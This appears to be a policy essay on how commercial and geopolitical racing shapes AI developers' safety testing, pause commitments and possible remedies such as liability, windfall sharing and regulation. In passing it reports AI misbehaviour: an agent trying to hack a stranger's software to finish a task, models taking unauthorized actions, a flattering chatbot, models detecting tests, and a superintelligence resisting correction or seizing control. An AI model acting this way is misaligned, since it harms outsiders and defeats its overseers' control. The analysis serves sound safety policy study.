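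Democratic majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote the report, but they relied on internal emails, test records and interviews with Boeing's own managers. They have strong evidence that competition from Airbus determined how fast Boeing worked, but it is less clear that competition explains why Boeing withheld information. They also blame weak regulation, and former employees told the committee that Boeing had put finance ahead of engineering since a merger in 1997. Airbus faced the same competition, so rivalry alone does not make such a failure inevitable.

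### When competition raises quality

Competition can also save lives. In 2006 England's National Health Service began to let patients choose where to have planned treatment. The government fixed the prices, so hospitals could not compete by charging less. *Death by Market Power* (Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper, 2013) compared hospitals that had many nearby rivals with those that had few, before and after the reform. Where hospitals faced more competition, patients became less likely to die and went home sooner, and their treatment cost no more.

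In vehicle inspections, by contrast, competition lowered quality. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce, Snyder and Toffel, 2013) examined 28 million emissions tests at more than 11,000 American inspection stations. Stations with more local competitors passed more vehicles, and they were more likely to lose the customers they failed. The stations competed to please drivers, who pay for the test and want to pass it, although everyone nearby breathes the exhaust.

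| Competition | What attracts the reward | Who can judge quality | Who bears most of the harm | Effect on quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Protein structures** | Publishing first | Any expert, after publication | Later researchers | Lower |
| **737 MAX** | An efficient aircraft, available soon | Mainly Boeing | Passengers and crew | Lower |
| **English hospitals** | Better care at a fixed price | Patients and their doctors, in part | Patients | Higher |
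| **Vehicle inspections** | A pass | Drivers and inspectors | People who breathe the exhaust | Lower |

Competition can lower quality even when the quality is visible. The quality scores of protein structures are public, but scientists still rush because whoever publishes first gets most of the credit. Drivers know when a vehicle inspector is lenient, and they prefer it. Airline passengers, by contrast, want safe aircraft but could not have known about software that most pilots had never heard of.

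English hospitals competed under better conditions. The people choosing a hospital had some information about its quality and would suffer if it was poor, and no hospital could win by charging less or by being the first to treat a patient. Four cases cannot prove that these conditions explain the difference. Fixed prices, for instance, do not guarantee good results. Bennett and colleagues argue that limits on price competition can make misconduct more likely, because a business that cannot cut its prices has to please its customers in some other way.

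### How the conditions apply to AGI

Some AI products are in a similar position to the hospitals. A company that buys a coding agent has to deal with any bad code the agent writes, so competition should make such agents more reliable, at least where customers care more about reliability than about price or an early release.

The flattering version of GPT-4o was more like a lenient inspection, because users liked the fault. A system that harms outsiders is even more like one. If an agent finishes a job by attacking a stranger's software, as Claude Mythos 5 tried to do, the customer may get what they wanted while the stranger is harmed. Customers would have little reason to switch to an agent that did less harm to outsiders but finished fewer jobs, even if they could tell the two apart.

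The race to AGI rewards competitors much as the race to publish does. In Hill and Stein's model, scientists rush most when second place is worth little, a rival is almost certain to be working on the same project, and both started at about the same time. Three frontier American companies are all trying to build AGI, and they release models within weeks of one another. If the first to build superintelligence gained a decisive advantage, second place might be worth almost nothing.

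The protein evidence is a good reason to expect some loss of quality in AI, but it cannot show how large the loss would be, because the conditions differ. Scientists in the model learn nothing about their rivals until someone publishes, whereas AI companies can test each other's products every few weeks. An AI company also earns money from each system it releases during the race, so a reputation for poor work can make it lose customers before the race is over.

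### Whether someone could repair a rushed AGI

Ordinary AI systems are often easier to fix than protein structures. OpenAI withdrew its chatbot update that flattered users within days, while a better version of a protein structure takes years to appear on average. A company that rushes out a chatbot may therefore do less lasting damage than a biologist who rushes an experiment.

Repair worked in biology partly because a flawed structure stays in the archive and does nothing. Anyone can look up its score, and any scientist with the money can try again. An uncontrolled superintelligence might resist correction, and if it killed everyone or permanently took control, no later project could recover 75% of the loss.

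A machine may stay in use after a fatal accident even if it cannot resist being withdrawn. Airlines kept flying the 737 MAX after its first crash. The American regulator reviewed MCAS, and a draft report from February 2019 found that Boeing had complied with the rules and that no corrective action was necessary. Regulators grounded the aircraft only after the second crash, a month later, and Boeing redesigned MCAS to use two sensors.

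The chance to repair an AGI would also depend on how suddenly it arrived. If AI improves gradually, developers may find and fix many faults in weaker systems before anyone builds one that could prevent its own repair. A sudden leap would give them much less practice.

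## What AI developers have cut and kept under pressure

Since 2024, AI companies have shortened some safety tests, published some safety reports late and withdrawn promises to pause. They have also delayed models, limited who could use them and moved engineers from products to security. Competition is an obvious explanation for the cuts, but a company might also spend less time on tests because the tests have become faster or because it now thinks a danger is smaller.

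The best evidence that competition led a company to make a cut is the company saying so, though a company can blame its rivals for something it wanted to do anyway. Staff complaints can show that a company hurried, but they often don't show why.

### Weeks and days instead of months

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024. According to Windows Central's *OpenAI reportedly sent RSVPs for GPT-4o's launch party even before testing began*, the company sent invitations to the launch party before its safety team had tested the model. A member of the team told the Washington Post that the tests took one week. The employee said this was long enough but admitted that the timing had been "squeezed". An OpenAI spokesman said the launch was stressful for the safety team but denied that the company had cut corners.

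The early invitations are more worrying than the single week, because a fixed launch date leaves little room for bad results. If testers find a serious fault on the fifth day of a seven-day test, they have two days to understand it before somebody has to cancel the launch. William Saunders, an engineer who had left OpenAI that February, said he had noticed a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet shipping dates. These accounts are good evidence that the launch date determined how long the tests lasted, but weaker evidence of competitive pressure, since a company without rivals can also set a date and stick to it.

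In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut testing further. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) says the newspaper spoke to eight people familiar with the matter, and that staff and outside groups had recently had only days to assess new models. GPT-4's testers had six months in 2023, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. One current tester called the change reckless, and some researchers said OpenAI no longer tested rigorously for dangers such as help with biological weapons.

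The reports of shorter tests are credible because they draw on eight sources. Both articles link the shorter tests to OpenAI's efforts to stay ahead of its rivals, and City AM names Google, Meta and xAI. That explanation is plausible, but it comes from the journalists, and OpenAI gave a different one.

OpenAI said in its policy on severe dangers, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), that new training methods let it improve models more often and with less training, so it needed automated tests that could keep up. Comparing six months of testing with a few days exaggerates the change if OpenAI was releasing many small updates instead of one large model. A company that tests 13 updates for two weeks each does as much testing as one that tests a single model for 26 weeks.

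But some dangers take longer than two weeks to find, however many short tests a company runs. OpenAI planned to supplement its automated tests with slower studies by experts, which it calls deep dives. Every model covered by the policy must go through the automated tests, but if the results stay below a set level, OpenAI's safety advisers can decide that no further action is necessary. If the automated tests miss a danger, the model might therefore never get the slower study that would have found it.

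OpenAI also said in April 2025 that even its most advanced models could not yet cause severe harm in areas such as biology, with or without safeguards. If so, months of testing would have prevented little harm. But the company expected its models to become dangerous soon, so this reason for short tests would not hold for long.

Automated testing has improved since then, at least for some dangers. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of building a system that could match the hundreds of participants in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for finding weaknesses, at getting around its filters for chemical and biological weapons. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company reached this goal in October, almost three months early, after comparing the system with bounties it had run between April and September. The faster test may also be a better one in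 this case, although Anthropic judged its own success. A filter is also easier to test than a model's regard for strangers, because it is usually obvious when someone has got past it.

Rapid development can make a slow test less useful even if nobody shortens it. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to find out whether its models gave people dangerous help with biology. The results were ambiguous, and Anthropic (2026) complains that more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. If a trial takes eight months and a company releases a model every two months, the results describe a model that is four releases old.

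Testing less often can be an improvement. In 2024 Anthropic completed a round of evaluations three days later than its rules allowed, and responded by extending the interval between rounds from three months to six because, it said, the old schedule had encouraged rushed work. Anthropic (2026) also admits that some of its 2024 evaluations left out basic techniques for getting a model to show its full abilities. The longer interval makes sense if the company uses the extra time to fix such faults, but it also lets a model improve for longer between checks.

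### Late and missing safety reports

AI companies usually describe their tests and safeguards in a document called a system card. OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* is dated 8 August 2024, almost three months after the model's launch. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* reports that OpenAI also launched its Deep Research tool in February 2025 and its GPT-4.1 model that April, both before publishing a safety report.

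When a report comes out after a model's launch, outside experts can't use it to raise objections before people start using the model, though the tests may still have been done on time. On 15 April 2025, the day after the GPT-4.1 launch, OpenAI said it would continue to publish its findings with each frontier model release. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives GPT-4o as an example, even though that model's report came out three months after its release. The promise also depends on what counts as a frontier model. OpenAI's policy covers smaller updates only if they have a plausible chance of reaching a new level of danger, and the company's own advisers decide unclear cases.

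These delays are weak evidence about competition. A team in a hurry might put off the report until after the launch, but so might a team that thought few people would read it.

Chinese developers have released most of their models without a safety report. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, cites an analysis of 857 model releases between 2021 and September 2026, of which 3.6% (about 31) came with one. Companies probably skipped the reports because neither customers nor officials expected them. Deadlines are a weaker explanation, since nearly every model lacked a report, whether or not its release was urgent.

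### What OpenAI may do if a rival is careless

Under the 2025 version of its framework, OpenAI may also "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require" for a particular kind of danger if another developer releases a system that poses that danger without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm rigorously that the other developer had done this. It would also have to find that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce it publicly, and remain "more protective than the other AI developer".

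OpenAI's reason is that a careless rival would make the world more dangerous whatever OpenAI did, so OpenAI's own safeguards would achieve less. This is reasonable for some kinds of misuse. If OpenAI's model refuses to help a criminal make a dangerous virus, the criminal can use a rival's model that will help anyone.

The reasoning is much weaker for a system that might cause a disaster by itself. Suppose a rival releases a system with a 5% chance of escaping control, and OpenAI releases another with the same chance. If the two risks are independent, the chance that at least one escapes is almost 10%, so OpenAI's caution would have reduced the risk almost as much as if the rival had released nothing. The condition about overall risk should prevent OpenAI from lowering its safeguards in this case, but OpenAI would be judging its own compliance.

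The condition that OpenAI stay more protective than the rival offers little protection by itself. If the rival's model blocked 20% of dangerous requests, OpenAI could cut its own rate from 95% to 21% and still meet the condition. A rival's carelessness could also affect OpenAI's safeguards without a formal adjustment, because OpenAI's advisers consider the risk from other companies' models whenever they decide whether safeguards are sufficient.

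This clause is strong evidence that OpenAI expected competition to put pressure on its safeguards, but not that it has lowered any. The same document commits the company to halt development of a model that reaches the framework's highest danger level until it has specified adequate safeguards, although the clause about rivals covers that level too.

Another change in the framework has little to do with rivals. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reports that OpenAI stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. The company explained that the framework covers harms that kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and that persuasion did not fit. It said it would address persuasion through other policies, such as its ban on using its products to manipulate political views. Critics can dispute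 this changed view of the risk, but OpenAI did not justify it by pointing to a competitor.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic gave competition as a reason when it dropped its best-known promise, which was to pause training under certain conditions. Its original Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, tied each level of capability to a set of safeguards. The policy, as quoted by PC Gamer, said this "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's safety procedures could not keep up.

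Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force from 24 February, separates what the company will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic said of the industry recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It described a collective action problem in which, if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

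The company was blunter with journalists. Firstpost reports that it attributed the decision to "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Semafor quotes an executive who told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

This is the strongest evidence so far that competition made a developer give up a precaution, because Anthropic said so both in the policy and outside it. The company also gave other reasons. Its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, and the old policy might have required security that no company could achieve alone. It cited a RAND report that called the highest level of security "currently not possible". A promise to pause until that level was achieved could have meant stopping for years. A company without rivals would have had the same problems with testing and security, but it would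 have lost much less from a long pause.

Anthropic replaced the old promise with three narrower ones that depend on its competitors. Only two of them can require a delay, and both apply to "highly capable" models, which could fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, leading research teams.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Will it delay a model to do so? |
|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic is clearly ahead** | A strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe | Yes, while it believes it has a significant lead |
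| **All competitors with such models have strong safety measures** | To match or exceed their overall reduction of risk | Yes |
| **A competitor has a much better precaution at a similar or lower cost** | A significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

None of these promises requires Anthropic to delay in a close race with one careless rival, the situation where many of the models of racing predict the most danger. The promise for when Anthropic is ahead resembles the behaviour of the leader in the 2013 model, which takes more precautions as its lead grows. The promise to match careful competitors suits a coordination game, but it applies only if Anthropic has strong evidence about all of them. If each of four competitors independently had an 80% chance of being demonstrably careful, the chance that all four were would be only 41%. Two companies with the same rule could also wait for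 each other, since neither would have to act until the other had strong measures in place.

The new policy also requires Anthropic to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by comparing its models with those of its rivals, its board and the trust that elects most of the board must approve the report. Outside experts must review reports on highly capable models if Anthropic removes important information from the public version. These rules make it harder for the company to take a risk quietly but do not prevent it from taking one.

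In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. This gives outsiders less assurance than a promise would, because Anthropic can decline to pause without breaking its word. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments in February, and that some now consider all such commitments worthless. A promise to pause matters most when a company has a lot to lose by pausing. If companies withdraw the promise as competition grows, it protects the public only when those companies have little reason to hurry.

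### The people who left and the people who signed

In May 2024, OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI much more capable than people, after both of its leaders had left. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Georgetown Law reports that nearly half of OpenAI's researchers on AGI safety left in the following months. Competition might have shaped the company's priorities, but so might the wish to sell more products.

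More safety staff left in 2026. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) lists four recent departures from OpenAI, including Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, and Chloé Bakalar, its head of ethics, who had been there less than a year. The list alone does not show why they left. Even if they left for ordinary reasons, OpenAI could take fewer precautions until it found people with similar experience.

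Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September and was open about his reasons. *The real AI threat isn't China, it's accelerationism* (Hyams, 2026) quotes his warning that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. On 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Coxon spoke outside its San Francisco headquarters to more than 100 protesters who wanted a ban on using AI to build more capable AI. His resignation is good evidence that someone with inside knowledge was afraid, but it is less informative about whether Anthropic had cut a particular precaution.

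In *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement published in July 2026, 1,171 employees of the leading AI companies write that every company and country "is under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research. They ask the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of this automation. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, added in a personal comment that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

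The statement carries weight because its signatories include Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, who help decide how fast their companies go and were describing pressure on themselves. It also suits them to say that only governments can solve the problem, since this excuses them from slowing down in the meantime. Companies did, however, slow down briefly later that summer.

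### The pauses of 2026

After Claude Mythos 5 and another Anthropic model caused trouble outside their tests in July, Anthropic paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks.

Anthropic paused some AI training following rogue agent hacks, and was the second leading developer to reveal such a pause, after OpenAI (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI had also delayed the release of its Astra model in August because hackers might use it to outpace defenders (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

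Anthropic's pause also affected its products. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) says that about 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy, and that product teams stopped developing new features. Each reassigned team had to meet security standards before it could return to its old work. This is better than a fixed delay, which a team could wait out without meeting the standards.

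The developers gave up a lot to take these measures, which is real evidence that they can put precautions first in a close race. Because the incidents were public, carrying on as usual would have damaged the companies' reputations, which made the measures easier to take. It also helped that OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down at about the same time, so each lost less ground to the other than it would have by pausing alone. Former OpenAI board member Helen Toner called the company's pause a positive sign and said that what matters is whether companies give themselves enough time to meet reasonable safety standards. Axios noted that neither company was stopping altogether.

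On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. This time the delay did not follow an incident. The passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) is about pretraining, the first main stage of building a model, though some reports described a pause in releases. Delaying pretraining is the stronger precaution, because a company that only delays a release can still use the finished model for its own research, and someone can still steal it.

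Amodei called a six-week delay very substantial in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. It would use up half of a three-month lead over a domestic rival, but only about a fifth of the average American lead over China. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company was also moving more than 100 employees from the teams that build its models to safety and security work, in addition to several dozen it had already moved.

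Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% after the announcement, or about $105 billion at the valuation from its public sale. This suggests that investors don't always punish caution, but they might have taken the delay as a sign that the next model would be very powerful, especially given rumours that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption. Anthropic had also just raised its money, so disappointing investors was less risky than it would have been a month earlier.

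The same announcement gives a rough idea of how much competition still limits the company's caution. Amodei wants developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic itself will try waiting 14 days. It may have practical reasons to start with a short trial, but the difference is what one would expect from a company that would accept a long wait if its rivals had to do the same.

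### Models for selected users only

Developers have also kept some of their strongest models from the general public. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because of its ability to find weaknesses in software, and in October Google opened Gemini 4 Carbon only to selected users. A company that does this gives up sales, at least for a while, though it may also have reasons besides safety, such as a shortage of chips to serve everyone.

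A restricted release protects the public from misuse and gives defenders time to repair their software. It does much less to slow the race, because the developer can keep using the model to build a better one. It may even weaken restraint, which in Fudenberg and Koh's model is harder to sustain when companies can build up capabilities that their rivals cannot see.

The restriction may not last long either. The Next Web points out that Anthropic filed for its stock-market listing just four days after releasing a version of its strongest model, which it had earlier held back for safety reasons. The timing looks bad, but it does not show that the release was unsafe, because Anthropic could have finished its safeguards in the meantime. A careful developer should withhold a model until its safeguards are ready.

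### Safety as a selling point

Amodei thinks competition can also make developers more careful. In Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*,

 he describes how this works in recruitment. When candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He calls this a race to the top, and accepts that commercial competition also drives a race to the bottom.

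Anthropic's 2023 policy is the best example. Within months of its publication, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar policies, and some companies later built filters like Anthropic's to block help with biological weapons. Anthropic also developed stronger filters because of the policy and switched them on in May 2025, at a cost it considered reasonable. Anthropic is not a neutral judge of its own influence, but the existence of its rivals' policies can be confirmed independently.

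Mowshowitz doubts that this is a good bargain. In Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*,

 he argues that Anthropic encourages other companies to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety practices, and that even the best practices are far from adequate. Amodei concedes part of this, since he says a leading company has more influence on the others but also speeds up the field.

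Companies can copy each other's safety cuts as easily as their precautions. When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, Mowshowitz asked why anyone else should make one. Companies copy what helps them attract staff and customers, so a race to the top works best for precautions that are visible and fairly cheap, such as a filter against biological weapons. A six-month pause is visible but very expensive, and customers can't easily see careful work on a model's goals.

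Chinese companies have recently begun to take more visible precautions too. Thorbecke reports that Tencent published an 81-page system card for its Hy4 model and was the first major Chinese AI company to include independent evaluations of frontier risks. DeepSeek paid an outside group to assess whether its V4 Pro system could escape human control. Moonshot reduced its latest model's hacking abilities, and Zhipu (Z.ai) reviewed the security of GLM 5.3 before letting people download it in stages. Alibaba kept the more powerful version of its new model closed, although that also makes it easier to charge for.

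These steps are too recent to show whether the companies would delay an important model for safety, but they weaken the argument that American precautions would only help careless Chinese rivals. The companies may be responding more to expected regulation than to customers. Chinese officials have announced plans for a law covering the whole life cycle of AI, and a government framework released in September added the danger of losing control of AI. A company that expects the same rules to bind its domestic rivals loses less by adopting them early.

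## Ways to weaken the incentive to hurry

Developers hurry because first place is worth more than second, and because other people would suffer much of the harm from an accident. Governments could weaken both incentives. They could also bind every competitor to the same rules, make a rival's victory less frightening, or limit the speed of progress. Most of these measures require things that are hard to get in a race, such as a promise the winner will keep or an inspector both sides trust.

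### Sharing the winner's gains

In Tan's model, a player prefers to deploy AGI first when the prize exceeds I/((1 − 2S)π), where I is the cost of deploying, π is the chance that the AGI is safe, and S is the follower's share of the prize. A larger share for the follower raises this threshold because a player loses less by coming second. Tan suggests a windfall clause, an agreement made before anyone has won that the winner will share its gains. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the idea in 2020.

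Someone who counted both players' losses would deploy only if the prize were above (I + 2(1 − π)D)/π, where D is what each player loses in a catastrophe. The rivals wait that long if the follower's share is

S = (1 − π)D/(I + 2(1 − π)D).

With I at 1, π at 0.8 and D at 10, the follower has to receive 40% of the prize. If D is 100, the share rises to about 49%. As the catastrophe gets worse, the required share approaches half but never reaches it.

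If the players split the prize equally, neither wants to go first, because the leader gets no more than the follower and also pays the cost of deploying. Each might then wait for the other even if the AGI were safe and useful. Tan thinks it is better to err toward waiting, since the harm from delay is limited and the harm from a catastrophe may not be. This argument is good if the danger is extinction, but weaker if the likely accident is small and the AGI could cure diseases.

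Under a sharing agreement, the winner would have to share its advantage just when it had the least reason to. No court could force a government with a decisive military advantage to comply, though a court could make a company honour a contract.

Money is also the easiest part of the prize to share. Suppose that military superiority makes up 60% of AGI's value to a government, and that the winner keeps this but splits the other 40% equally with the follower. The follower then gets 20% of the total value, and the threshold rises only from 1.25 to 2.08. A windfall clause therefore suits companies competing for profits better than governments competing for security.

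### Making haste cost more

A shared catastrophe drops out of Tan's comparison between leading and following because it hurts both players equally. A fine that only the leader pays does not drop out. If the leader owes an extra amount P when its AGI proves unsafe, it deploys first only for a prize above

(I + (1 − π)P)/((1 − 2S)π).

If the follower gets nothing, P must equal 2D for the leader to wait as long as someone who counted both players' losses. The table uses the same numbers as before, with D = 10.

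| Follower's share | Leader's liability | Prize above which a player deploys |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 1.25 |
| 20% | None | 2.08 |
| None | 10 | 3.75 |
| 40% | None | 6.25 |
| None | 20 | 6.25 |
| 20% | 10 | 6.25 |

The last row shows why Tan recommends using both measures. Sharing and liability, each at half strength, together have the same effect as either one alone at full strength, and each is easier to obtain at half strength.

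Liability and prize sharing affect the players differently even when they produce the same threshold. At a prize of 6.25, a leader with a liability of 20 expects to lose 2, and so does the follower. The leader deploys only because following would be just as bad. With a 40% share for the follower and no liability, both players expect to break even. Both measures delay a reckless deployment, but sharing also removes the leader's fear of losing by following.

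No company or government could pay twice the cost of a global catastrophe, as Tan concedes, and there might be nobody left to collect the money. Tan therefore wants developers to hand over capital before they deploy, either to an independent custodian or through a catastrophe bond. A developer that deployed without an independent safety certificate would forfeit the money even if nothing went wrong, and the custodian could collect it at once.

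This design needs less money than Tan's formula implies. Under the formula, the leader pays only if its AGI proves unsafe, which happens 20% of the time in the example. A developer that deployed without a certificate would always lose its deposit, so a deposit of 4 would deter it as much as a liability of 20.

The design depends heavily on whoever issues the certificates. If an inspector passed a dangerous system, the developer would get its deposit back and have an excuse. Tests for misalignment are still poor, and some models can detect when they are being tested. Tan adds that a leader might consider the deposit a reasonable price for total dominance. A winner with that much power might also take the money back.

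Liability works better for accidents that people survive. If an AI agent damages a stranger's software, the victim can sue and the developer can pay. The prospect of many such claims would give companies a reason to care about people who are not their customers.

### The same rules for every company

A company that waits three months for safety tests may lose customers to its rivals, unless the law makes them wait too. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three proposals before the US Congress in early December 2026, none of which is law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones. They would also leave stronger state laws in force.

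| Proposal | Backing | How it differs from the others |
|---|---|---|
| **FRONTIER Act** | Representative Lori Trahan, who has revised it | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| **MONITOR Act** | Senator Adam Schiff | Requires approval before the release of an advanced model |
| **SAFE AI Act** | A discussion draft with one Republican backer | Puts government evaluators inside companies, makes developers liable for unintended harm to third parties, and lets the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow |

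The FRONTIER Act could stop the worst releases, but without binding standards companies would be less sure how much care was enough. A company under pressure might do as little as it thought the regulator would accept.

Requiring approval before release, as in the MONITOR Act, protects customers and the public from a model that fails its tests. It offers less protection against a developer that uses the model privately to build a better one. Companies might also race to finish their models so that they could apply for approval first.

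The SAFE AI Act would affect the incentive most directly. If it limited how fast capabilities could grow, a company that skipped precautions would gain little from the time it saved. Its liability rule would also make companies pay for some of the harm that others now bear. However, most of its measures would start 18 months after Congress passed it, and companies might hurry to finish their riskiest work before then.

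American law also does not bind developers in China. It would help most with the race among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which are much closer to one another than to their Chinese rivals. President Trump is another obstacle, having said in November, "I oppose strong regulations that seek to control and suppress SI", using his own term for AI, and added that he would not allow them. If he vetoed a bill, Congress would need a two-thirds vote in each house to override him.

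Rules can also waste benefits if the danger is small. In *To Regulate or Not* (2020), The Anh Han, Luís Moniz Pereira and colleagues studied developers that copy whichever strategy earns more. In a short race for a very large prize, a careless developer works s times as fast as a careful one but has a chance p of a setback in which it loses everything. Two careful developers each earn half the prize in the normal time, a rate of 1/2, while two careless ones each earn s(1 − p)/2. Both earn more if they are careful when p is above 1 − 1/s.

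A careless developer always beats a careful one to the prize, so the careless one earns s(1 − p) and the careful one earns nothing. If half of all developers are careful, careful developers earn more on average only when p is above 1 − 1/(3s).

If careless developers are 1.5 times as fast as careful ones, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. Below 33%, developers are better off hurrying, so strict rules delay useful products for little gain. Between 33% and 78%, they would all do better with care, but haste spreads anyway, so rules help. Above 78%, haste is so dangerous that care spreads without rules. Han and colleagues also found that, under some conditions in slower races, society would gain from encouraging developers to take more risks.

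In Fernández Domingos and Han's later experiment, people hurried about as often at a 90% risk as at 60%, so it may be unwise to assume that extreme danger makes rules unnecessary. Stafford and Trager also object that Han and colleagues leave out strategic choice and let a kind of natural selection weed out unsafe developers. That process works only if some developers survive, and a single failure with a superintelligence might leave none. The 33% threshold also covers only the developers' own gains and losses, so rules would be worthwhile at a lower risk if a setback hurt outsiders as well.

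### Sharing knowledge with a laggard

A country's laws can bind its own companies, but rival governments have to negotiate with each other. Stafford and Trager propose a pact in which the leading country shares some of its discoveries and the lagging country gives up one dangerous line of research in return. The lagging country gets useful technology that the leader has already tested, so it does not have to repeat the leader's mistakes. The leader no longer has a rival close behind it in the most dangerous research.

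Sharing knowledge with a laggard would work better than paying it to stop racing. A laggard could accept a single large payment and carry on racing. With regular payments, the leader would have no reason to keep paying once it was too far ahead to catch, and a laggard that foresaw this would refuse the deal. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to rejoin the race if the leader breaks its promise, so the leader has a lasting reason to keep it.

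Whether the two sides can agree depends on the gap between them. If ordinary advances in AI bring only small benefits, the leader can persuade a laggard to stay out if it is far enough behind. If those advances are valuable and first place matters a lot, the laggard has to be close enough to force the leader to bargain. In some cases the gap must be neither too small nor too large. Stafford and Trager found that an agreement can survive even if neither side can fully observe what the other is doing.

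In one simple version, the leader would hand over all its research up to a certain date. If the United States is seven months ahead, a cutoff of seven months ago would give China little of value. A cutoff of three months ago would leave the United States with a lead of about three months. The sides could also agree on a list of milestones and a schedule for disclosing them.

Stafford and Trager compare this to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries that renounce nuclear weapons receive help with civilian nuclear power. In the early 1960s President Kennedy warned of a vast increase in the number of nuclear-armed states within a decade. About 40 countries can now build nuclear weapons, but only nine have done so. Stafford and Trager think civilian help and protection from nuclear-armed allies were among the reasons that countries such as Egypt and Ukraine went without nuclear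 weapons. Critics reply that the help has spread weapons technology.

Safe technology would be harder to separate from dangerous technology in AI than in the nuclear field. A power station is visibly different from a bomb, but a model that repairs software can also find ways to break into it. A laggard might therefore have to give up valuable products along with the dangerous research, and would want a lot in return. American policy, including the chip controls, also works against such a deal.

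It may be easier to start by sharing safety research. The United States could show China how to test an AI system for deception without giving it a more capable system. But this would be a smaller reward for staying out of the race, and in Stafford and colleagues' earlier model, making a dangerous technology slightly safer can tempt both sides to use it.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

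The American and Chinese governments have begun with talks, a much more modest step than a pact. In September, Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that they had held their first dialogue on AI, even as Trump publicly rejected guardrails. Trump and President Xi Jinping then met in Washington, and both governments published the results. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their statements, which differ slightly.

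| Subject | White House, 25 September | Chinese State Council, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| **Dialogue on risks and benefits** | The countries "established" a Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | The two sides agreed on the establishment of an AI Dialogue |
| **Next exchange** | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| **Emergency contact** | They agreed to set up a channel for "SI incidents" | They agreed to set up a channel for "AI incidents" |

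Trump prefers to call AI in general "super intelligence", so the dialogue is not specifically about systems far more capable than people. The White House said both countries had agreed to use his term, but China still used "AI" in its statement.

*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that some people compare the U.S.-China AI safety channel to the Cold War "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow. It is unclear which incidents would be serious enough to justify using the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, although analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

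Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, in Shenzhen. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump told NBC the two had agreed it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but that "we didn't get into the definition". The same day he spoke against strong regulation of AI. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that he opposed global rules that could constrain the technology, while Xi called for the two countries to address its security risks and keep it under human control.

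The next day the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described a further understanding about weapons. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that people should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes. He also described the rule more narrowly, as a ban on launching a major military operation without human involvement. The narrower version would not cover the many small decisions an army makes for every major operation. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) points out that neither side has explained how the rule would work.

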